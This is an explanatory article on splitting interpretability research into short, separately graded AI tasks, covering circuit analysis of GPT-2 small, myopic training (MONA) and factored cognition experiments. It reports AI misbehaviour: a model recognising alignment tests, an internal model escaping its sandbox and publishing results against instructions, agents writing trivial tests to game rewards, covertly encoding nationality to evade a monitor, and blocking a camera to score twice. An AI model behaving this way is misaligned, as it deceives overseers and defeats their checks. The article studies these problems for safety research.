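# Splitting Interpretability Research into Short, Separately Scored Tasks

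## Ambitious interpretability and the proposal to divide it

Interpretability research tries to explain what neural networks do by examining their internals. Developers write the procedure that trains a network, but training sets the parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that no person chose and almost nobody can read. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms in those numbers.

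The work is slow by hand. Five researchers needed a full paper to explain how one small model from 2019 picks the right name at the end of one kind of sentence, and their explanation had gaps. Some people therefore hope that AI systems can do most of the work without being given long, open-ended research projects. People would divide the work into short tasks, grade each one separately, and still choose the questions and judge the answers themselves. It is not known whether this approach could ever explain a large model completely.

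### Neurons, features and circuits

The model in that paper is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested it on 100,000 sentences of this type and found that it rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. One simple way to find the right name is to list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers wanted to know whether the network does something like this, and where in the network it happens.

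GPT-2 small splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each. Twelve layers, one after another, read these lists and add to them. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a block of neurons, each of which computes one number from the list at a single position. At the end, the model converts the last position's list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each of these steps as it processes a particular text.

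*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, explains that interpreting a network one neuron at a time works badly because single neurons, like attention heads, tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so the properties overlap. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that each respond to one recognisable property of the input.

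A sparse autoencoder is the standard tool for finding them. It is a small extra network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here each $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises using many features at once. The dictionary that Joseph Bloom trained for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, 32 for each of the 768 numbers. A language model then reads texts on which a feature is strongly active and writes a short label for that feature.

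A feature's label can score well without explaining the model's behavior. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) ran Bloom's dictionary on 300 sentences of the Mary and John type, with a stricter test in which the first word generated had to be the right name. The model passed 79.7% of the time. One feature, whose automatic label was about cryptographic keys and scored 96 out of 100, was about 56 times more active on the failures. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which someone hands over "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. If the word "keys" had caused these failures by activating an encryption concept, removing the feature from the model's activations should have raised accuracy on those sentences. Instead, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature was also the strongest correlate of failure in only one of five random samples of sentences.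 This is a single feature at a single layer of a very small model, so it is little evidence of how often labels mislead.

Explaining a behaviour requires finding its circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections that carries it out. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John sentence has 26 attention heads, and its main groups follow the recipe fairly closely. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name mover heads away from "John", so that they copy "Mary" into the output.

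The evidence for claims like these comes mostly from activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the procedure. Applied to the example, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on a near-twin in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right ending is "John", but overwrite one head's activation with the saved one.
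3. See whether the scores shift back towards "Mary". If they do, that head carries information that separates the two sentences.
4. Repeat for every head.

The altered prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Swapping in other names while keeping the grammar the same locates where the model stores the names, while changing a name so that none repeats identifies whatever depends on the repetition. Copying activations from the original run into the altered one shows which parts are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying them the other way shows which parts are necessary. A head can be sufficient without being necessary if another head could do the same job alone, because breaking one of them then changes nothing. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the gap between the scores for the two names shrank by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over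 the copying.

As a final check, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values. The full model's mean score gap is 3.56, and the circuit alone falls 0.46 short of it, so it recovers 87% of the behaviour. The circuit did worse in a deliberate search for weak spots. For some sets of heads, removing the set from the circuit and from the whole model gave results that differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's score gap. The researchers also largely did not examine the neurons.

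### Full understanding and useful understanding

Ambitious interpretability aims to explain fully and faithfully how a neural network computes what it does. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) treats the Mary and John circuit as an early and clumsy result by that standard, because it uses more than two dozen whole attention heads to explain one simple behaviour and does not attempt to explain the neurons. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, reports that his team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels). He concedes that the comparison is loose, because his team trains new models built to be easy to read rather than explaining existing ones.

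Gao wants full understanding mainly because a model's outward behaviour is often not enough to determine what it is doing, especially when the worry is that it is scheming (hiding its aims from the people who train it). He compares the gain to a programmer's move from scattered print statements to a proper debugger. He also expects future AI to look very different from today's, and thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working, or at least to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

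A commenter on the essay doubted that the goal makes sense, arguing that a capable AI contains more detail about the world than a person can hold, and that being certain of the answer to even one question requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If the goal is only to get answers that are more robust than those of less ambitious methods but short of proof, the commenter saw no clear reason to still call it ambitious. Gao acknowledges that full understanding might not be possible but defends pursuing it as a bet with a very large payoff.

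Pragmatic interpretability means using partial understanding of a model's internals for a specific practical purpose and testing it on a measurable stand-in task. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its move to this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), four days before Gao's essay. The team's main reason was the results so far. Near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far off to them, whereas partial understanding was already proving useful. Sparse autoencoders kept leaving substantial errors, and self-repair, such as by backup heads, made causal experiments harder to interpret.

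The DeepMind team's favourite case concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour on alignment tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a "this is a test" direction by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, which didn't require finding a circuit. When they subtracted that direction, the misbehaviour rate rose to roughly 8%. The DeepMind team notes that the direction might have carried some misbehaviour of its own, but thinks this is unlikely.

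Both camps want to measure progress with numbers, but they disagree about which ones to trust. Gao would score the explanation itself, for example by replacing a feature's real activations with those its label predicts and checking that the model still works. He admits that the strictest tests of this sort currently give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, which he takes as a sign that there is room to improve. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving one such score, how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuild activations, and was disappointed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the announcement, Nanda said that he had learned little in the first half of that year. He learned more from practical tasks: sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools beat them when the researcher already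 knew which concept to look for. The team still counts full reverse engineering as "one bet among several", but wants to judge it by how much it helps on tasks as well. Any scheme that grades small pieces of interpretability work faces the same dispute, because the value of the pieces depends on the quality of the scores.

### The proposal

Another commenter on Gao's essay defended the ambitious goal on different grounds, arguing that research that looks very limited now may still be promising if ten more years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour, could lead to useful results. Dividing the work is one proposal for using that labour. It relies on bounded tasks, which have a fixed input, a fixed output and a stopping point set in advance. It also relies on separate scoring, which grades each task on its own output and gives no credit for what happens later. The alternative, end-to-end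 scoring, rewards a whole chain of work based on its final result.

| Step | Example from GPT-2 small | What can score it | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label features | "Refers to cryptographic keys" | Whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new text | AI |
| Locate a circuit | 26 attention heads | How much of the behaviour survives without the rest of the model | AI, or a search program it runs |
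| Explain the parts | "This head copies the name it attends to" | Agreement with further experiments | AI |
| Test the explanation | Repeating "Mary" should confuse the model | Whether the prediction comes true | AI runs the test, a human judges the answer |
| Pick the next question | Another behaviour, or a better dictionary | Nothing fixed in advance | Human |

Wang and colleagues actually made the prediction about "Mary." If the model finds the answer by spotting the repeated name, a sentence that repeats both names should mislead it. They inserted a remark about Mary's day between the two halves of the example, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the remark was about John, the rate was 0.4%. An AI could run a test like this in minutes once somebody had thought of it.

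Models can already produce something that looks like the third step. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reprints a GPT-5 answer that describes the name movers correctly but wrongly describes the inhibition heads as lowering the subject's score directly. Wang and colleagues found that these heads turn the name movers' attention away from the subject. The answer also attributes its list of heads to published work, so it may be based more on the literature than on any experiment, which makes a famous circuit a poor test of the skill.

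The chain is also less linear than the table suggests. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing the components and validating the descriptions. They note that when validation fails, either the description or the decomposition needs work. A failed test does not show which. The proposal leaves that diagnosis to the human, who also directs the rest of the research by choosing the questions, concepts and methods and deciding when to abandon a line of work.

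Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, gave an early sketch of such an arrangement in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He lists interpretability among the kinds of safety research that AIs could do through fairly short experiments and papers, with people and other AIs supervising over short timescales. In a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he is most hopeful about work that experiments or formal methods can check, and suggests using a lot of it to help safely automate the remaining, more conceptual work.

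### Two meanings of "horizon"

Discussions of this proposal use "horizon" to mean two things. One is the length of a task, which researchers usually measure by the time a skilled person would need to do it. The other is how far an AI's training rewards it for looking ahead, which depends on whether the reward is based on the next answer, the state of things after a week, or a result a year away.

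Carlsmith gives examples in which the length of a task differs from how far ahead the AI is trained to look. Suppose someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year repeatedly asks an AI for the next step and rewards each suggestion on its merits as soon as it arrives. The project lasts a year, but the AI's only incentive is to make the current suggestion look good. Conversely, developers can use short conversations to train a chatbot to care about distant outcomes, for example by teaching it to refuse help with a bomb that would not go off for a decade.

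In practice, longer projects tend to mean longer waits for reward, because the simplest way to train an AI for month-long projects is to reward it at the end of the month. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah estimated that present training extends over at most perhaps a week or a month, and predicted that models would learn to grab whatever reward is available within that span. Separate scoring is meant to keep the wait for reward short however long the research programme runs, so that the AI has less reason to form long-term goals.

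Dividing the research is meant to avoid long-horizon agency, in which an AI plans and acts over many steps towards a distant result and chooses the steps in between. An AI would need a lot of it to run the whole interpretability programme alone. Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes scheming more likely, since an AI gains from faking good behaviour now only if it has goals that doing so would help it achieve later. People want interpretability partly to find out whether an AI is scheming, and a schemer in charge of the research could shape what they find. Carlsmith nonetheless expects companies to train long-horizon AIs, because customers want things like higher profits a year from now.

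OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it), then posted results publicly despite instructions to share them only on Slack. OpenAI paused internal access, added monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

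## Why separate scoring might avoid long-horizon goals

Training can reward an AI for the results of its work or for the way it does the work. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun placed AI systems on a spectrum between the two. A process-based system works through a task in steps that people can understand, and people supervise each step of its reasoning. An outcome-based system learns as a whole from its final results. Most systems fall in between.

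Their example of the outcome-based end is MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its networks represents the position, another predicts the next position, and a third rates positions and suggests moves. Training adjusts all three together to win, so although the second network looks like a model of the game, the positions it predicts need not mean anything to a person. At the other end, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

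Long tasks rarely come with steps that a person can supervise. Stuhlmüller and Byun therefore see the fundamental problem as reducing long tasks to short ones that each make sense on their own, an idea known as factored cognition. People can then demonstrate each short task and give feedback on it. Their example divides a literature review on iron supplements into clarifying the question, searching for papers, checking whether each paper's participants were similar and whether its trial was randomised, discarding the papers that fail, and summarising the rest. Interpretability research would divide in much the same way, into labelling features, tracing circuits and testing explanations. Experiments on divided work are needed to find out whether hard problems can still be solved when split up like this.

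They favor this approach for two reasons. It can work where results arrive too late to learn from, or never arrive, as they think is the case in AI alignment research. It also leaves no measure of final results for the AI to game. They expect that a sufficiently capable system that learns from a flawed measure will eventually find it easier to tamper with the measure than to do the job.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect strong pressure toward end-to-end training. A developer can take a system that is broken into sensible parts and train them all against one overall metric. The metric will almost always improve, but the parts stop having separate meanings, as happened in computer vision and language processing. Stuhlmüller and Byun imagine a process-based system that protects itself with an internal evaluator, which rejects any change that would blur a component's role. A reader answered that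 the people maintaining the system would have little reason to build in such a rule, since they would want the better metric. This pressure may be weaker in ambitious interpretability, which has no agreed measure of total understanding to train against. Pragmatic interpretability uses stand-in tasks, which provide the kind of metric that developers are likely to train against end to end.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) had already applied a similar idea to advanced AI as a whole. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future of many AI services, including one that develops new services, instead of one agent with its own goals. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he described a service as something AI does for people "in bounded time with bounded resources", and research and development as a collection of fairly narrow technical tasks. If a task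 has a fixed budget and a fixed end, effort spent on a distant goal is wasted, so strong optimisation should remove it. Drexler accepts end-to-end training inside a single service. He also warns that such services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and says researchers need to study how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among them.

### What each scheme rewards

Reinforcement learning makes the actions that earned reward more likely. Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$, $a$ the action the AI takes there, and $r$ the reward. End-to-end training favours the action that maximises

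$$r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what might happen next, including the AI's own later actions. If only the final result earns anything, every $r$ except the last is zero. Separate scoring drops the sum and favours the action that maximises

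$$r(s_i,a)$$

This is the first formula with $\gamma = 0$. Researchers call such training myopic.

The two can disagree. For example, suppose an AI labels a feature and later, as a separate task, designs and runs a test of that label. An accurate label ("ports in northern Europe") might pass the test 70% of the time, because its predictions are specific enough to fail. A vague one ("places and things to do with them") might pass 95% of the time, because almost any result fits it. All the scores in the table, including these, are invented.

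| What earns the reward for the label | Accurate label | Vague label | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end: the later test passes | 0.70 | 0.95 | Vague |
| Separate: the label predicts where the feature is active and where it is silent | 0.80 | 0.50 | Accurate |
| Separate, but poor: the label fits the texts on which the feature is most active | 0.85 | 0.98 | Vague |

Discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$ does not help, because the vague label still scores higher in the first row, 0.855 to 0.63. Under end-to-end training, the AI gains by making its own later test easy, and it may learn to do this without anyone noticing a bad step. The good separate score removes that gain. The poor one favors the vague label again, because nobody checks whether the label also covers texts on which the feature does not activate. Separate scoring shortens the period over which an AI can exploit a score,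 but it does not improve the score itself.

Experiments with chatbots show the same weakness. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training against a reward model, a network that grades replies, first on single replies and then on whole simulated conversations. In both cases the reward model's grades kept rising while performance on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. The chatbots also learned some of the same tricks in both cases, such as stacking several questions in one reply. The paper also notes that rewarding only the next reply is known to make the conversation as a whole worse.

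### Approval in place of later results

An AI that gains nothing from later success has no reason to prepare for it. A label might predict a feature's activity well and still be useless to whoever has to trace a circuit with it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to supply the missing foresight through the reward. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the senior author is Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. Training favours the action that maximises

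$$r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the ordinary reward for the present step and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, another AI or a hand-written rule. It can take as long as it likes and even commission research, but it must not wait to see the step's actual results. In the invented example, an overseer who knows that someone will use the label to trace a circuit could give the accurate label extra credit for being precise.

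MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs at least two actions that would not have earned that reward separately. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states and rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to impress its overseer at the current step.

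The experiments used three settings built to make reward hacking easy to observe. In each one, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The coding setting is the closest to interpretability because the AI helps write the measure by which others judge its work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the AI to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then trivial code that passed them. It earned high reward but did badly on proper tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better code. This held over ten training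 runs of each kind, although the researchers had to prompt the model to be a "bad programmer" at the start so that it had room to improve.

In the second setting, the same model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from that version alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly without setting off the monitor, which it could do only by conveying nationality indirectly. It described a Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio as very low, but wrote that the same finances left an English applicant with "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, its performance collapsed. The MONA agent stayed near 70% with or without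 the swap.

The third setting was a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gains a point per box, and the game ends when a camera sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The myopic agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers trained the agent over a longer horizon, it became more likely to block the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good results without hacking.

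The method can rule out good ideas that an overseer doesn't recognize in advance. Top players at first thought AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol was a blunder, and understood how good it was only after the game. An overseer who had to approve it beforehand would probably have refused. In interpretability, the equivalent might be a strange way of dividing up a network that nobody would approve before seeing how much it explained. Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, because the dangers it guards against were still small. Their evidence is also limited, since the two language-model settings have only two steps each and the only longer setting is a toy problem.

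The rule against looking at later results is hard to keep, because the natural way to judge an early step is to see whether the later ones succeeded. A laboratory could easily start grading labels by how often the circuits built on them held up. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in their loan application experiment. They had a frozen model make a decision from each rewritten application and used the frozen model's success as the approval. The AI learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model used that cue, so the hacking returned.

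Checking the immediate result seems safer. In the discussion of a companion post also titled *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, Shah recommended that the overseer of a computer-using agent should see the immediate result of each action. Testing a label on new text is a check of that kind, since nobody has to wait for a later task. The same discussion distinguishes MONA from what people usually call process supervision, in which a developer can grade every step and still pass later rewards back to earlier ones. The ordinary agents in these experiments were trained that way, and they hacked. So giving each interpretability task its own grade is not enough unless the training also stops later grades from counting towards earlier work.

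Good approval is also hard to supply. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid with the boxes and replaced the original, perfect approval with small classifiers trained on sample runs. In the original data, agents hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA they never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Agents trained with Heath's best learned approval also never hacked, but they behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at almost everything has no opportunity to hack. Heath also ran most configurations only once, with at most 3,072 training steps against about a million in the original, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath describes a similar difficulty for automated science. An overseer that judges experiments by whether the results are statistically significant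 rewards false discoveries, and one that only checks that researchers followed their registered plan may be too strict for them to discover anything.

### Research under short-term supervision

Avoiding long-term goals is only useful if an AI can do the research without them. Carlsmith thinks this is true of the short, supervised safety work in his sketch. People can consider the long-term effects of the AI's proposals themselves, so they don't need to build an AI that cares about the next century.

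Some work may require planning that people can't do, but Carlsmith argues that people can often recognise a good step that they could not have thought of. In his billion-dollar example, if the person can tell good steps from bad ones, the AI's best way to earn a reward now is to suggest steps that lead towards the money. He says it may be best to think of such an AI as a succession of separate agents, each with a very short-term aim. He assumes that the AI cares only about the immediate reward and is not powerful enough to seize control of it.

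Carlsmith expects an AI that can fool its supervisor to produce plans that look good but do not work, which he finds less alarming than plans designed to lead to an AI takeover. In interpretability, though, such an AI would produce a convincing but false account of a network, and people might rely on it to decide whether that network is scheming. How much this matters depends on whether people can check the work. They can test a single label's predictions in minutes, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a thousand labels and circuits together explain the model.

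Carlsmith also grants that developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to keep them short-term, and that methods of this kind may be less competitive than simply training AIs to pursue long-term results.

### Plans and goals from other sources

A bounded task can still involve a lot of planning. Labelling one feature takes a few model calls, but an AI that locates a circuit might run experiments for hours, and a single grade at the end would score all that work end to end. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as people can evaluate accurately, but well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable damage. For a very capable AI, that could mean small steps. Dividing research into large, natural pieces such as "find the circuit" is convenient, but it conflicts with this advice.

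Someone also has to write the list of tasks. Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest that for larger projects the system could do this itself, since "task decomposition is another subtask, after all." But if an AI decides what everyone else works on, that AI does the long-term planning. If developers reward it when the project succeeds, they bring back end-to-end scoring at the planning level, where it has the most influence. If they reward it when people judge its list sensible, the setup resembles MONA, and the AI has little reason to propose a plan that its overseers cannot understand.

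Drexler is less worried. He argues that high-level design breaks down into subtasks that do not need an agent, that AI can safely provide planning as a service, and that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. The claim about competition looks doubtful if choosing questions by hand slows a laboratory down. Having people choose the questions and diagnose failed tests avoids the problem, because humans then do the planning. The problem may still return gradually as people start to approve lists of questions that they no longer have time to read.

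A laboratory is also unlikely to train a new model for this work. Drexler wrote his report just before the first GPT-2 paper, and he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Today a laboratory would more likely give short tasks to a general model that its developer has already trained on long ones. If the laboratory uses its scores only to accept or reject answers, the model keeps whatever abilities and goals it already had. MONA would then describe how people use the model and would not affect its goals.

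The usual reply is that a system's abilities are separate from its goals. Drexler argues that a system can have broad knowledge and still stick to a narrow task, as a translation program does. A laboratory can also start a fresh copy for each task and keep no memory between them, which makes a long plan hard to carry out even for a model that has one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of such schemes, has said that a planner like this is "one line of outer shell command" away from being dangerous. Carlsmith agrees that people could easily turn a short-term agent into a long-term one, but he adds that the wrong command makes many things dangerous, and that a tool someone could misuse differs from one that already has dangerous aims.

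Further training may help with habits the model already has. In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues also started from an agent that already blocked the camera, and myopic training removed the behaviour. That agent acted on a grid of sixteen squares, however, and the result may not carry over to a language model, whose habits come from a vast amount of text by people who plan. They point out that a model can pick up planning by imitation, in the same way that a system trained to predict the next word can write a coherent paragraph.

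In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the AI earned extra reward for mentioning nationality openly. The ordinary agent still hid it in the wording of its summaries. The researchers think the starting model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this shaped which strategies it tried. If habits from earlier training can persist despite a direct reward for the opposite behavior, goals might too. The researchers give no guarantee against this. During a task, a model might reason about what it wants and choose a single step that commits its later copies to pursuing it, even though the training doesn't reward this.

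## Experiments on dividing problems among workers with little context

An AI that does one short task at a time and remembers nothing of the others is much like a temporary worker who joins a project halfway through and leaves ten minutes later. Researchers tested this way of working first with people and later with language models. The results varied greatly with the kind of problem.

### People working in ten-minute turns

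Ought tested factored cognition with human volunteers. Its project overview, *Factored Cognition*, lists the tools Ought built, including Mosaic, a web app for splitting questions into smaller ones, and Relay, a programming game.

Ought's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes a relay game. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and code. One of the easier ones asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player saw only the problem, and had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. The notes and code then went to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. The chain ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

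Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, worked on them for 48 hours in total, and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes on such a problem. The relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each, so one success in ten looks poor. But the work was spread very unevenly. Fifteen of the problems had chains of five players or fewer, so they got at most 50 minutes of work, and longer chains might have solved some of them.

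Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with people working alone. They concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on problems of this kind, and that players might improve with practice. Goldhaber later added that he could not tell whether the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software was to blame.

The individual chains are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, three players built quickly on each other's work and got the answer. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because one line of code set a digit incorrectly. The error remained to the end because nobody could understand the whole program and search it for a bug in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million, so the problem still counted as unsolved.

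One player recalled opening a ten-page document of failed attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read it. That player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write without understanding the rest. Players began to label their notes so others would know what to skip, and some spent whole turns tidying up.

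Relay players could still see everything that earlier players had left behind. In Mosaic, which Ought used in 2019, each person saw only one sub-question. Ought then switched from dividing up the answering of a question to dividing up the judging of an answer. In January 2020, Evans posted an update on experiments in which people evaluated arguments this way. Judging matters for interpretability too, because people are supposed to judge what the AIs produce. But Ought had said in 2019 that its experiments so far were meant to improve the set-up, which changed from week to week, not to gather data on the underlying question.

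### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay he called a rant that people cannot divide problems in general. He was mainly criticising proposals in which an AI imitates a person who can pass sub-questions to copies of that AI, which can do the same. His evidence was the record of human organisations, which he considers far easier to get and more plentiful than evidence from new experiments.

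Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, giving production lines and competitive markets as examples, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But a scheme that depends on division for everything has to split each problem, then split the pieces, and one piece that nobody can split may ruin the result.

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, doubted that the record of organisations applies to copies of one imitator. Economists mostly attribute the inefficiencies of firms to conflicting interests among their people, and the copies would have the same interests. They could also spend far more labour on coordination than any company can afford. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks much of the difficulty lies in credit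 assignment, working out which work deserves the credit or blame for a result. He also expects false claims to spread without anyone intending it. If a worker deep in the tree sends back an urgent and persuasive message instead of an answer, the people above may pass it on because it is persuasive.

Another reader objected that adding people to a project still helps, though by less and less, and that companies do things no individual could, often by dividing the work. A different reader asked whether the scheme would do better if workers could run experiments on a large share of the sub-questions, because experiments could expose persuasive falsehoods. Interpretability is unusually well suited to this, since anyone with a copy of a network can change its activations and see what happens.

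Wentworth's argument is also weaker against a pipeline in which people choose the tasks, because a person can take on the whole of a question that is hard to divide. Such questions still limit how much work the AIs can take over. If most of the important questions in interpretability are hard to divide, the AIs will mostly save people time on easier questions.

### How errors multiply

Mistakes accumulate even when a problem divides cleanly. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

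$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Now suppose a check follows each step. It catches 90% of errors, never rejects correct work, and lets the worker try again. On any attempt, the worker gets the step right 95% of the time, makes an error that the check catches 4.5% of the time, and makes an error that the check misses 0.5% of the time. A caught error only leads to another attempt, so each step ends correctly with probability

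$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.005} \approx 0.9948$$

and the chain of 20 succeeds about 90% of the time. The same calculation gives the other figures here:

| Share of errors the check catches | 20 steps all correct | 100 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no check) | 36% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 59% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

Rejecting correct work is much less harmful than missing errors. If the check that catches 90% of errors also rejected a fifth of correct steps, the chance of completing 20 steps correctly would fall only to 88%, and the worker would need about 1.3 attempts per step instead of 1.05.

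The check has to recognise a wrong step, even one that looks right, using only the information available at that point in the chain. That is easy when a step has a single right answer or when a mistake breaks something visible. The 41 relay players had no check that could identify a line of code that ran normally but did the wrong thing. They could see that the final answer was wrong, but not which line to fix.

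The calculation also assumes that retries are independent. If a worker makes the same mistake on a hard step every time, and the check misses one error in ten at random, unlimited retries will eventually let the wrong answer pass.

EleutherAI, an open research group, saw errors build up in an early GPT-3-era test of factored cognition on arithmetic. As the sums became more deeply nested, the language model made more mistakes and more often returned something unusable, such as an expression with unbalanced brackets.

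### A million steps without an error

Voting can replace the check when there is no separate way to recognise mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D-1$ moves. In earlier tests, language models that had to produce the whole list of moves did well up to five or six disks and then failed every time. The paper uses 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

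Each move came from a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the new position, which were the only results passed to the next call.

Several calls answered each step independently, and the system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose a call gives the right answer with probability $p$, and only one wrong answer competes with it. Waiting for a lead of $k$ votes then selects the right answer with probability

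$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Small increases in $k$ greatly improve the chance of an error-free run. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured, a single call per step has almost no chance of completing a million steps without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. For the 20-step chain at 95% per step, a lead of three would raise the chance of success from 36% to 99.7%. The actual run of over a million steps contained no errors.

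Meyerson and colleagues also worked out what this costs. Let $s$ be the number of steps in the task, $c$ the price of generating one step, and $m$ the number of steps that each call handles. The expected cost is roughly

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}$$

The lead $k$ needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, so when each call handles one step, the total cost grows as $s \ln s$. The cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, $m$, because votes match only if their whole sequences of steps match. At 95% accuracy per step, giving each call 20 steps instead of one makes the job about 2.7 times as expensive, and giving it 100 steps makes it about 160 times as expensive. This is a strong argument for very small tasks, provided that somebody can define them.

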